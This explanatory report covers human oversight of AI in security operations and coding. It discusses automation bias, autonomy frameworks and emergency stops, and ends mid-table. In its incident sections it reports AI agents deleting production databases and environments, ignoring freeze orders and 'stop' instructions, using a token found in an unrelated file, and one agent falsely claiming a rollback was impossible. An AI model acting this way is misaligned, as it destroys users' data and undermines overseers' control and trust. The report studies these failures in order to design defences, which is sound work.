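In October 2026 Antipov reported that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without it. The source is almost certainly Bono's trial, which has matching numbers. Microsoft ran the trial to test its own product, an AI agent that sorts emails reported as possible phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving away passwords or money).

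The trial had 167 professional analysts. One group of 56 saw the AI's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the top of the queue. A control group of 52 got the emails in random order, with no help from the AI. The other 59 got the emails in the AI's order without knowing that the AI had set it. Bono drew the emails from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious.

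The AI had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes for the analysts to catch. For some malicious emails, he replaced the AI's verdict with "not malicious" and added a plausible explanation taken from a harmless message. Each analyst's queue of 25 had five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones, and the verdict attributed to the AI was wrong for one email of each kind. The group with AI was told that about 80 per cent of its "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

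| Type of email | Analysts' errors with AI | Analysts' errors without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI flagged it | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, AI cleared it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, AI cleared it | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, AI flagged it | 54% | 48% |

Analysts with AI missed 46 per cent of the attacks that the AI had cleared, 2.7 times the share the control group missed. They seem to have accepted its "malicious" verdicts less readily than its clearances, and they spent about 50 per cent longer than the control group on malicious emails. The differences between the groups are statistically significant only for emails that the AI cleared.

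Antipov's version is therefore easy to misread. Analysts with AI missed about three times as many of the attacks that the AI had cleared, but the table implies that they missed only slightly more overall, an average of 0.94 of the five malicious emails in a queue, compared with 0.89 without AI. Analysts with AI raised far fewer false alarms.

The trial gave analysts a reason to defer to the AI. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one point for recognising a harmless one, and speed also counted towards their pay. On the 20 emails that the AI had cleared, an analyst who accepted every verdict without checking would have scored 19 points. Analysts with AI averaged about 18.5 points, and those without it averaged 15.7.

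In a real company, a successful phishing attack may do far more than four times the harm of a false alarm. If the error rates stayed the same, checking the cleared emails would be better than accepting them unchecked once a missed attack was about five times as bad as a false alarm. Once a missed attack was about 14 times as bad, the analysts without AI would do better on those emails than the analysts with it.

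Bono instead concludes from the same results that analysts should not review emails the AI has cleared, since they mostly agree with it about those emails. Microsoft's product works this way. This saves time, but in the trial the analysts with AI still caught 54 per cent of the attacks it had cleared, and under Microsoft's arrangement they would catch none. Reviewing the 20 cleared emails took them about 37 minutes, or a little over an hour for each attack caught. That may well be worth the time for a company's finance department, although real queues have fewer attacks among the cleared emails, so each catch would take longer.

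The exact size of the effect is also in doubt. Analysts with AI saw the cleared emails after all the flagged ones, while the control group saw all emails in random order, so the order could explain some of the difference. A third group had the AI's order without its verdicts, which could help separate the two causes, but Bono reports error rates only for the other two groups. The AI's "mistakes" were on emails it had in fact classified as malicious, and attacks that an AI really misses may be harder for people to spot too. Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email in a single session, so the study can't show how vigilance changes over months of use.

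Still, Microsoft had little reason to look for this weakness in its own product, which makes the finding more credible. A study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), fits the same pattern. Analysts and the AI disagreed outright on seven cases, and in all seven the AI judged the activity malicious while the analyst closed the case as harmless. Only one was clearly the AI's mistake. The study cites this as evidence that analysts didn't trust the AI blindly. That is fair for the AI's alarms, but the seven cases are little evidence of what analysts would do if the AI wrongly cleared an attack.

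Analysts seem to know about this danger. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), SOC practitioners ranked overreliance on AI above its tendency to make things up, and most wanted a person to stay in the loop. One suggested training models to lean towards false positives. Bono's results partly support this, because people seem to check alarms more carefully than reassurances. But more false positives would also lengthen an alert queue that most teams already can't finish.

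### Approving a coding agent's requests

Developers face a similar problem when a coding agent asks permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of these requests. It warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them.

The approval rate alone doesn't show that this has happened. If 93 per cent of the requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 93 per cent. A company could learn more by planting requests that look harmful but can do no damage, then measuring how often people approve them and whether they do so more often after fifty harmless requests.

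Many users stop approving individual steps as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This may be a better use of their attention, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted something that nobody can restore.

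### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

Having the AI explain its answers often fails to stop people from relying on it too much. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. In Bono's trial, analysts could read a reasonable-sounding explanation for each wrong verdict. A link to the record that supports the verdict would probably help more than another paragraph of reasoning, as long as the analyst can check the record quickly.

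Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer. An analyst might have to record a verdict before seeing the AI's, or give a reason why the AI could be wrong. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and deliberate pauses serve the same purpose. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that stricter versions led to better decisions, but people found them less pleasant to use.

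It doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three such methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Nobody seems to have tested the method on security analysts who are short of time. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes a related experiment, in which senior and junior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure with different kinds of AI output.

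Judging every case first would also use up most of the time the AI saves. A team could instead do this for a random sample of cases. For the average organisation in TechSpective's survey, which gets 4,330 alerts a day, judging 5 per cent of them at two minutes each would take one of its seven people about seven hours a day. Sampling would keep analysts in practice, which Ghanem recommends as a remedy for Bainbridge's irony.

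However, if one alert in 10,000 is real, as researchers measured in the large SOC, a random sample would include a real attack only about once every six weeks. The team would have to add known attacks, like the planted flaws in code review, to test whether its analysts still recognise them when the AI labels them safe.

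## Limits set in advance, rollback and emergency stops

When nobody can approve each action in time, an accountable person can still decide beforehand which actions a machine may take on its own, on which computers or accounts, when and for how long. Under such pre-authorised limits, the online shop might let its defence disconnect any office laptop for up to an hour, day or night, but never the server that takes payments.

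Ghanem calls these limits an action envelope. The machine takes actions inside the envelope at once, and people audit them afterwards. Any other action needs approval first, and if it can't wait, the machine can't take it. An action belongs inside the envelope if the organisation can undo it before a mistake does more harm than the organisation can tolerate. A block that expires after an hour therefore qualifies more easily than one that lasts until somebody notices it.

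In some systems, such as the power grid in Yazdinejad and colleagues' example, waiting for a person would be unsafe. People instead exercise their authority beforehand, when they design the system and set its limits. They have more time to think than an analyst with a queue of alerts, but any mistake they make affects every later action.

Audits find such mistakes slowly. Suppose a defence makes 200 blocks a day, 1 per cent of them wrong, and an analyst checks a random 5 per cent. The analyst will see a wrong block about once every ten days. People who can't log in will usually complain sooner, so a team should count complaints as well as audit results.

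### Ghanem's levels, roles and criteria

Ghanem sorts actions into five levels according to how much the machine may do without approval:

| Level | What the machine may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supply information while a person does the work | None given |
| 1 | Propose an action, which a person decides on and carries out | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
| 2 | Prepare an action and carry it out once a person approves | Merging AI-written code that handles log-ins or permissions |
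| 3 | Act alone within set limits, while a person can veto or halt it | Blocking a suspicious source, with automatic expiry |
| 4 | Act alone, with people informed afterwards or not at all | Removing duplicate alerts |

People have three roles. An operator approves or carries out individual actions at levels 0 to 2. A supervisor watches the machine at level 3, adjusts its limits within company policy and can stop it. An accountable owner decides which actions may reach levels 3 and 4, and answers for the results. The owner should not belong to the team that builds or runs the models. Some decisions are always made by people, including whether to change the machine's limits or retrain a detector.

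Five criteria determine the highest level an action may have. If a defence disconnects the accountant's laptop by mistake, the *consequence* is a lost morning. *Reversibility* is good, because an analyst can reconnect the laptop in minutes. *Time-criticality* is high if an intruder might move on before a competent person could review the alert. *Verifiability* is poor, because no independent program can determine from the logs whether the accountant or a thief is at the keyboard. *Adversarial exposure* is high, because a thief can influence what the logs contain. Under Ghanem's rule, an action that is easy to reverse and can't wait may run at level 3, but one that is hard to verify and exposed to attackers belongs at level 1, where a person decides. Disconnecting the laptop can fit both descriptions, and the rule doesn't state which takes precedence. Ghanem's own examples let a defence isolate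 even a production machine at level 3 if the team has tested automatic restoration. This suggests that the laptop could qualify for level 3 too, though a cautious owner would choose level 1.

The condition for level 3 is also looser than Ghanem's description of the envelope. It allows level 3 for urgent actions that are reversible *or* that an independent check can verify. Read literally, this would let a machine take an irreversible action alone if a good enough check existed. That may be acceptable for deleting a file that exactly matches known malware, but for customer records an owner would do better to require both reversibility and an independent check.

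The framework also lets each owner decide what counts as high or low, so two companies could give the same action different levels. Ghanem's case for level 3 rests partly on an untested hypothesis that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample catches more errors than asking people to approve every one. Research on automation bias makes this plausible, but whether it holds probably depends on how many approvals people face each day.

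### SecODD's declared limits

SecODD, the framework by Kang and colleagues, borrows an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. SecODD defines a similar domain for a defence, with four dimensions. Kang and colleagues illustrate them with the limits a company might set:

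| Dimension | The defence may act alone | It may not |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and accounts | Test machines and test accounts | Customer-facing services and important production accounts |
| Time | Supervised normal operation and approved quiet periods | Maintenance, data migrations, software releases and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal or otherwise low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data and trade secrets |
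| Response | Alert, slow down traffic or isolate one machine | Cancel log-ins across the whole organisation |

Formally, the limits are a set of permitted combinations, a subset of

assets × times × data levels × responses.

Permission to isolate a test machine on a quiet day therefore doesn't extend to a payment server or to the night of a software release. A company can also define exceptions. For instance, it might temporarily allow the defence to isolate a production machine when there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent integrity check.

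A defence is in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it only proposes actions. In the reversible state, it acts alone, but only if the team can undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it takes serious actions that people authorised in advance and must review afterwards. In the halt state, it is suspended and keeps only minimal authority.

SecODD also treats human oversight as something a team can measure. The intervention probability is

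*P*(*s*, *t*) = the probability that a qualified person overrides the defence within a set time limit, given control state *s* and time *t*.

A team can estimate how often staff will intervene in time from drills, staff rotas and records of how fast people responded to past alerts. Suppose a company holds 40 surprise drills with a limit of five minutes, and staff meet it in 19 of 20 drills by day and 11 of 20 at night. The overall rate of 75 per cent would hide how much weaker oversight is at night. By default, SecODD requires 95 per cent of overrides to come within the limit. The records must include the drills that nobody answered, because an average delay calculated only from people who responded leaves out those who were asleep.

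If the probability is low at night, the company still has to decide what the defence should do then. In the advisory state, the defence would propose actions while an intruder worked, but nobody would be there to act on them. The company might instead let it take only actions that expire automatically, or pay for a night shift.

### A server isolated during a migration

Kang and colleagues apply SecODD to their hypothetical case, in which a defence mistakes an approved migration for ransomware, cuts off the server and freezes its account. An auditor then goes through the case step by step.

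The auditor first establishes that the defence was in the reversible state, then finds that the action was outside the declared limits because nobody had entered the migration in them. The defence passes the remaining checks, as the records are complete, people could have overridden it in time, and the rollback works. Kang and colleagues call these results illustrative because they follow from the scenario's assumptions and don't come from a real security operations centre.

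One proposal would have the defence give advice instead of acting whenever information about planned changes is missing, and require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything. After repeated false alarms on the same kind of important server, the defence would lose its authority to act on servers of that kind.

The scenario doesn't quite fit their own definitions. They list freezing an account on a critical system as a high-impact action, which needs stricter controls, but in the scenario they classify such a freeze as reversible. Their example limits would also have prevented the incident, because those limits exclude customer-facing services and migrations. Customers lose the service even though the override and rollback checks pass, and a rollback restores the server but doesn't recover the orders that customers placed elsewhere in the meantime.

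A countdown might help in such cases. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) describes a demonstration program from the Dutch research organisation TNO, modelled on naval radar and air traffic control. The program regularly restarts its components from clean copies to remove any undetected malware. Before restarting the main component, it could switch to a simpler backup and show the user a countdown with buttons for "execute now" and "postpone".

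If the defence in the migration case gave a minute's warning, an engineer at the screen could stop the isolation, which would go ahead if nobody was watching. But the delay would also give real ransomware another minute to encrypt files, and an intruder with an engineer's account could press "postpone". Finner and colleagues therefore rule out postponing restarts indefinitely.

They also describe cases where the right response is to hold back. A ship may need to keep its radar running during an emergency even if an attacker has probably compromised it. The owner has to set such priorities beforehand, because the network traffic doesn't show how much the crew needs the radar.

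### Two deleted databases

Two well-documented incidents with coding agents show what instructions, permissions and backups each do when something goes wrong.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. SaaStr reported that after nine days the agent deleted a database with 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. The data were real but the app was a demonstration, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

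Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025) and had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. But the freeze existed only in these instructions, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce one. The permissions didn't prevent the deletion either, because Replit used the same database for development and for the live app, so an agent that could change test data could also delete live data.

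A backup saved the data, although the agent had wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. As The Stack points out, Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that included database changes. A team should therefore keep and test its own recovery instructions in advance rather than rely on an AI system's answers.

Replit responded by separating the development and live databases, making restoration easier and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's *Development and production* now explains that changes during development don't directly affect live data. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan can restore a live database from seven days of history. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a real freeze, presumably because users have to leave it for the agent to do any work.

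PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental firms, lost its database on 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, says the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch between log-in credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

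The project's rules told the agent not to guess and not to run destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless someone asked for them. Crane regards the deletion as a breach of these rules. It did violate their spirit, but the rule about destructive commands didn't mention storage volumes. A longer list of prohibitions might have covered them, though Lemkin's eleven warnings suggest that clearer wording isn't a reliable safeguard.

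The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web addresses, without knowing that it could also be used to delete live data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Whichever account is right, a token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent had read or misread.

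At first the backups seemed to have failed completely. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning car-rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered all the data. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters. Customers evidently couldn't count on those copies, though. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer, whose volume was deleted on 13 April, that the loss was permanent.

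Railway already let people undo deletions made through its website for 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour period now applies to both. This would have helped Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes. But a firm whose data is deleted on a Friday afternoon would still be too late if it noticed on Monday morning.

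Railway has also added a limit that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. According to Railway's documentation, one command for deleting files won't run when an AI agent calls it. The limit covers only that command, and the April incident happened because the agent used a route that lacked the website's safeguards.

Two incidents can't show how often instructions fail, because cases where an agent obeys an instruction not to delete a database go unreported. The incidents do show that an instruction shouldn't be the only barrier. Ghanem concludes from the Replit case that what mattered was whether the data could be restored. That is right about the final loss, but restricted access would have spared both Lemkin and the car-rental firms the trouble.

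### What an emergency stop has to do

An agent may acknowledge a typed order to stop but carry on anyway. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user wrote "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. An emergency stop therefore has to work without the agent's cooperation. Ghanem argues that it should also come from outside the models it controls, because an attacker who has corrupted them may also have corrupted their built-in checks. A simple separate program can trigger the stop, as long as a person is responsible for the program's settings.

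Ending the agent's process is not enough, because the agent may have started other agents and its access tokens still work. Anyone who has copied a token can go on using it, so an emergency stop must also cancel the tokens and end any open sessions. SecODD requires at least two independent ways to halt a defence, in case an attack or a fault disables one, and requires the halt to reduce the agent's authority.

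Somebody then has to deal with half-finished actions. If the agent had copied half of the customer records it was moving, the shop needs to know which copy is current before it reopens. If a defence had disconnected the accountant's laptop for an hour and the agent was also responsible for reconnecting it, stopping the agent would make a temporary block permanent, so a separate program should keep the timer. Requests that the agent has already sent may still take effect, and in the PocketOS case nobody could have pressed a button in time to prevent a single request. Only a rollback can repair what has already happened.

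The stop must also leave some defence running. An organisation that switches off its AI-run defence during an attack still needs fixed rules that lock accounts after repeated failed log-ins, and people who can isolate computers by hand. Both should be in place beforehand, along with a way for staff to get in if the defence has locked their accounts.

The Australian government's standard for AI agents, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, calls for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning so that staff can contain harm and return to the last known safe state. Ghanem adds that teams should practise halting the system and record how long it takes. If only one manager has the password, for example, a halt might take twenty minutes, which is too slow for software that acts in seconds.

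American stock exchanges introduced automatic stops, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index pauses trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the trading day, and a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. The thresholds are public, and the exchanges apply them without consulting traders. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening.

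A defence could have a similar breaker on the number of its own actions. In another of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, a server's clock is wrong after maintenance, so employees' one-time log-in codes stop working. The defence misclassifies the failed log-ins as an attack and cancels credentials across the organisation. A breaker that paused the defence after 20 accounts and alerted an analyst would have limited the damage. If each wrongful block costs $50,000, a cap of 20 limits the loss to $1 million before an analyst reviews the blocks.

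Unlike an exchange, which can pause trading for buyers and sellers alike, a company can't pause its attackers. If an intruder has taken over 200 accounts, the cap leaves 180 of them open until the analyst responds. The breaker should therefore stop only further blocks, while monitoring and fixed rules continue. The analyst also needs a quick way to raise the cap.

Known thresholds can also change how people behave. China abandoned its market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 after four trading days, because investors seemed to rush to sell as prices approached the limit. Intruders who know about a cap might set off 20 false alarms and then begin the real attack.

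### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

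Much of the guidance concerns permissions. In one example, an agent that installs updates can write to a computer's entire file system. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider has no right to delete logs. If the agent had been able to write only to the files it updates, it could have installed the patch but not deleted the logs. According to a passage quoted by the news site AutoKaam, the agencies want organisations to prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until standards mature.

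Taken strictly, this advice would rule out letting an AI agent isolate any important server, since that is hardly low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) seems to allow defenders more freedom. In a notice of 24 July, it said that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence. It recommended requiring approval for riskier actions, having ways to interrupt or halt an agent, and granting more autonomy only as confidence grows.

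Low-risk tasks can still have irreversible effects. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports on an assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. The user hadn't approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. Limits need to cover other people's property and places in the queue as well as the user's.

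The guidance is advice, but Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. The people in charge must be able to oversee these systems effectively, override them and stop them in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date and says that some rules will start only in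 2028.

Most cybersecurity tools will probably remain outside Article 14 even then. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, but the European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* states that components meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals aren't binding, but courts take them into account when interpreting a law. Ordinary coding agents aren't listed in Annex III either.

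There may be exceptions, because under the European Union's amended definition a component also counts if its failure endangers people's health or safety. The European Commission's example is a crop-spraying system that is meant to save chemicals but could harm people nearby. By the same reasoning, a defence that can switch off equipment in a substation might qualify, particularly if it does more than cybersecurity. In an earlier document, described in Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, the Commission expected AI security components in connected devices to count as high-risk, though the 2026 amendment may have superseded that document.

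Article 14 therefore does not require most companies to have a stop button for their AI-run defences. They still have good reason to install one, because they bear much of the cost when a defence shuts down their business.

### Outdated limits, delays and harmless steps

Limits go out of date as a company changes. Employees change jobs, test servers go into production and tokens keep their permissions after the project they were for has ended. The Five Eyes guidance warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only when it starts, because an old "allow" then remains valid after circumstances have changed. Checking again before each action helps if the underlying records are current. Under SecODD, the system only gives advice when those records are missing or old. That is safer for customers, but it lets an attacker disable automatic containment by disabling the company's change calendar.

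Limits can be set to expire, as can the blocks they allow. If a permission to isolate warehouse computers ends after three months, its owner has to decide whether to renew it. But an owner with 400 such permissions may well renew them all without reading them, so fewer and simpler limits are probably better than a very detailed list.

Any pause for approval also gives attackers time, and they can look for situations in which a defence has to wait. SecODD's example limits exclude maintenance and migrations, when unusual activity attracts the least attention. An intruder who knows the date of a migration could encrypt files that night. The company could put extra staff on duty for those hours, or let the defence take smaller steps, such as slowing the server's file changes, while someone checks.

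Deciding whether to pause involves weighing the same harms as deciding whether to block. Waiting two minutes for an analyst makes sense when a mistake would close the shop, but much less sense for an office laptop that the team can reconnect in a minute. The hardest cases are urgent actions that nobody can undo. If the machine isn't allowed to take them, the company will sometimes suffer an attack it could have stopped, and its owner should understand and accept that risk in advance.

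Finally, a series of permitted steps can do harm that no single step would. The Five Eyes guidance notes that agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences and turn small errors into large ones. Isolating one laptop is easy to reverse, but isolating every laptop in the accounts department on payday may stop the company from paying its staff. A company can recover a deleted database if it has a backup, and deleting the backup does no immediate harm while the database exists. An agent that checks that both exist only once, at the start, could delete both.

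Neither framework fully deals with this. Ghanem's criteria apply to one type of action at a time. SecODD's four dimensions don't include what the defence has already done, unless the company adds it as part of the context. A cap on the number of actions would stop the laptop case but not the backup case, where two steps are enough. To prevent the backup case, the program that enforces the limits has to check the current state before every step and block deletion of the last remaining copy. Engineers can write such rules for the combinations they think of, and an off-site backup that the agent has no permission to touch protects the data against many of the others.

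## Finding the cause of a failure and who answers for it

After a failure, a company has to find out what to repair, and whoever suffered a loss wants to know who will pay. The question people often ask first, whether AI caused the failure, can have several correct answers.

Suppose the online shop's checkout stops working for an afternoon. An AI model may have written the faulty code, or an engineer may have written it on a model's bad advice. A coding agent may have deleted something the checkout needs, perhaps using a password that a manager should never have given it. Several of these can be true at once, and they need different fixes. For example, better tests won't help if the problem was the password.

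The usual test for a cause is whether the failure would have happened without it. If an agent deletes a database using a password it shouldn't have had, both the agent's action and its access to the password pass the test. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when several causes pass, people tend to single out something abnormal or a deliberate human act. Nobody has settled what is normal for coding agents, so companies and their critics can agree on what happened and still disagree about the cause.

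### AWS, December 2025

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites a Financial Times report that the interruption lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

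Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a news summary, adds that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to push changes, but had its operator's permissions in this case. Amazon also said that the event affected only one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it.

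The two accounts hardly conflict about what happened, since Amazon's statement doesn't dispute that Kiro deleted the environment. Kiro needed the permissions to do that, and the permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a less destructive method. Amazon treats the permissions as the abnormal part, but someone who thinks no competent engineer would have deleted the environment will say the abnormal part was Kiro's choice.

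Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but this doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to make it. To find out, Amazon would have to compare how often engineers and agents cause outages when doing similar work with the same access. The company told The Register that it had not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. According to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon provided no data that would let outsiders check this.

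Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect its AI products. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, says Amazon usually owns up to its failures well, and he could not recall the company publicly demanding corrections about an ordinary outage. It published two posts demanding corrections about AI in three weeks. Amazon has a motive to protect these products, because it sells Kiro and set a goal for 80 per cent of its developers to use the tool every week, but its explanation could still be right. Its main remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, would help prevent careless mistakes by engineers as well as mistakes by AI agents.

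Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But the newspaper later reported Amazon as saying that the second incident had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something went wrong internally and customers never noticed.

### Amazon's retail website, March 2026

In early March 2026, customers could not check out or see prices on Amazon's retail website for nearly six hours. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the outage was one of four high-severity incidents in one week.

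The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and gave "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors. The contributing factors it listed included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Roytburg writes that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

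Amazon replied that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The two sides may disagree largely because they are counting different things. The note is about a trend over several months, while Amazon's reply covers outages from about one week. "AI-assisted changes" also include more than "AI-written code", such as a setting that an engineer changes by hand on an AI tool's advice. Because the note did not name the incidents it referred to, we can't conclude from it that AI caused the six-hour outage. We also can't conclude from Amazon's reply that AI played little part in the earlier months.

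Amazon goes too far, though, in calling the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI", because by its own account the engineer acted on the tool's advice. An outdated page could also have misled an engineer who read it directly, but a reader can often tell that a page is old from its date or from the names of products the company no longer uses. Those clues disappear when a tool turns the page into a new, confidently worded answer. Showing the source and its date beside the answer would restore them.

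Amazon said it had updated its guidance and that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Reports differ on what else changed. According to the Financial Times, the note said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied any such requirement. Roytburg cites internal documents, first reported by CNBC, in which Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, and Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a three-month programme. Amazon seems to have tightened its controls on releases in some way, but a company would do that after outages whether or not AI was involved.

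The dispute also affects statistics about AI failures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents. Its entry on the Amazon outages, OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that presents inadequate review of AI-generated code as the established cause. The entry is dated 10 March, a day before Amazon published its denial. The OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views, but a researcher who counted them would still include these outages. Such counts, like surveys in which managers blame AI for outages, record what people believed rather than causes that anyone has traced.

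### Microsoft, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many people lost access to Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services for about 24 hours. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) describes the company's preliminary report. In July, to fix an earlier problem, Microsoft had updated the gateway servers that carry its network traffic. The update contained a defect that could make servers freeze under certain heavy loads. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they ran on older, weaker hardware that was less susceptible to it. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

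In November, nearly 14 per cent of the gateway servers' capacity was out of service, and a problem with Teams shifted its traffic to the gateways that also handle email. When North America reached its busiest hours, some servers froze. The system automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers, which is normally the right response, but the extra load made those freeze too. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers had stopped responding.

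In such a cascade, if total traffic stays the same and the remaining servers share it equally, losing 14 per cent of the servers increases the load on each remaining one by about 16 per cent. Losing 80 per cent gives each remaining server five times its normal load. Restarting servers didn't solve the problem, because many froze again as soon as traffic returned. Engineers took about three hours from the first high-priority alert to establish that the overload came from missing servers rather than from an increase in traffic.

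In its final report, Microsoft (2026) names a hidden defect in Windows as the cause and says that the reduced capacity, shifted traffic and peak hours would normally have been harmless, even together. This fits Hart and Honoré's observation, since the defect was the only abnormal condition. An engineer trying to prevent the next cascade might pay as much attention to the automatic redistribution of traffic as to the defect. If there had been a limit on how much traffic it could move to each server, only some users would have lost service.

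Microsoft said on 13 November that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage*. The redistribution ran at machine speed, but nothing suggests that an AI model chose it. Ordinary automation can clearly fail on a very large scale. Microsoft issued the denial before either report, and did not say in it whether any AI tool had helped write the July update.

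Microsoft also changed its explanation within a week. At first it mentioned a network capacity upgrade. In its preliminary report it attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, and in its final report to planned maintenance. Such revisions are normal in an honest investigation, but they are a good reason not to classify a failure from a company's first-day statements.

### The records an investigator needs

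Most of these disputes would be shorter if outsiders could see the right records. In their SecODD framework, Kang and colleagues want each action linked to the exact version of the model, prompt, policy, plug-in and playbook behind it. Much the same records would help with coding agents:

| Record | A question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | Was this the system the company had tested? |
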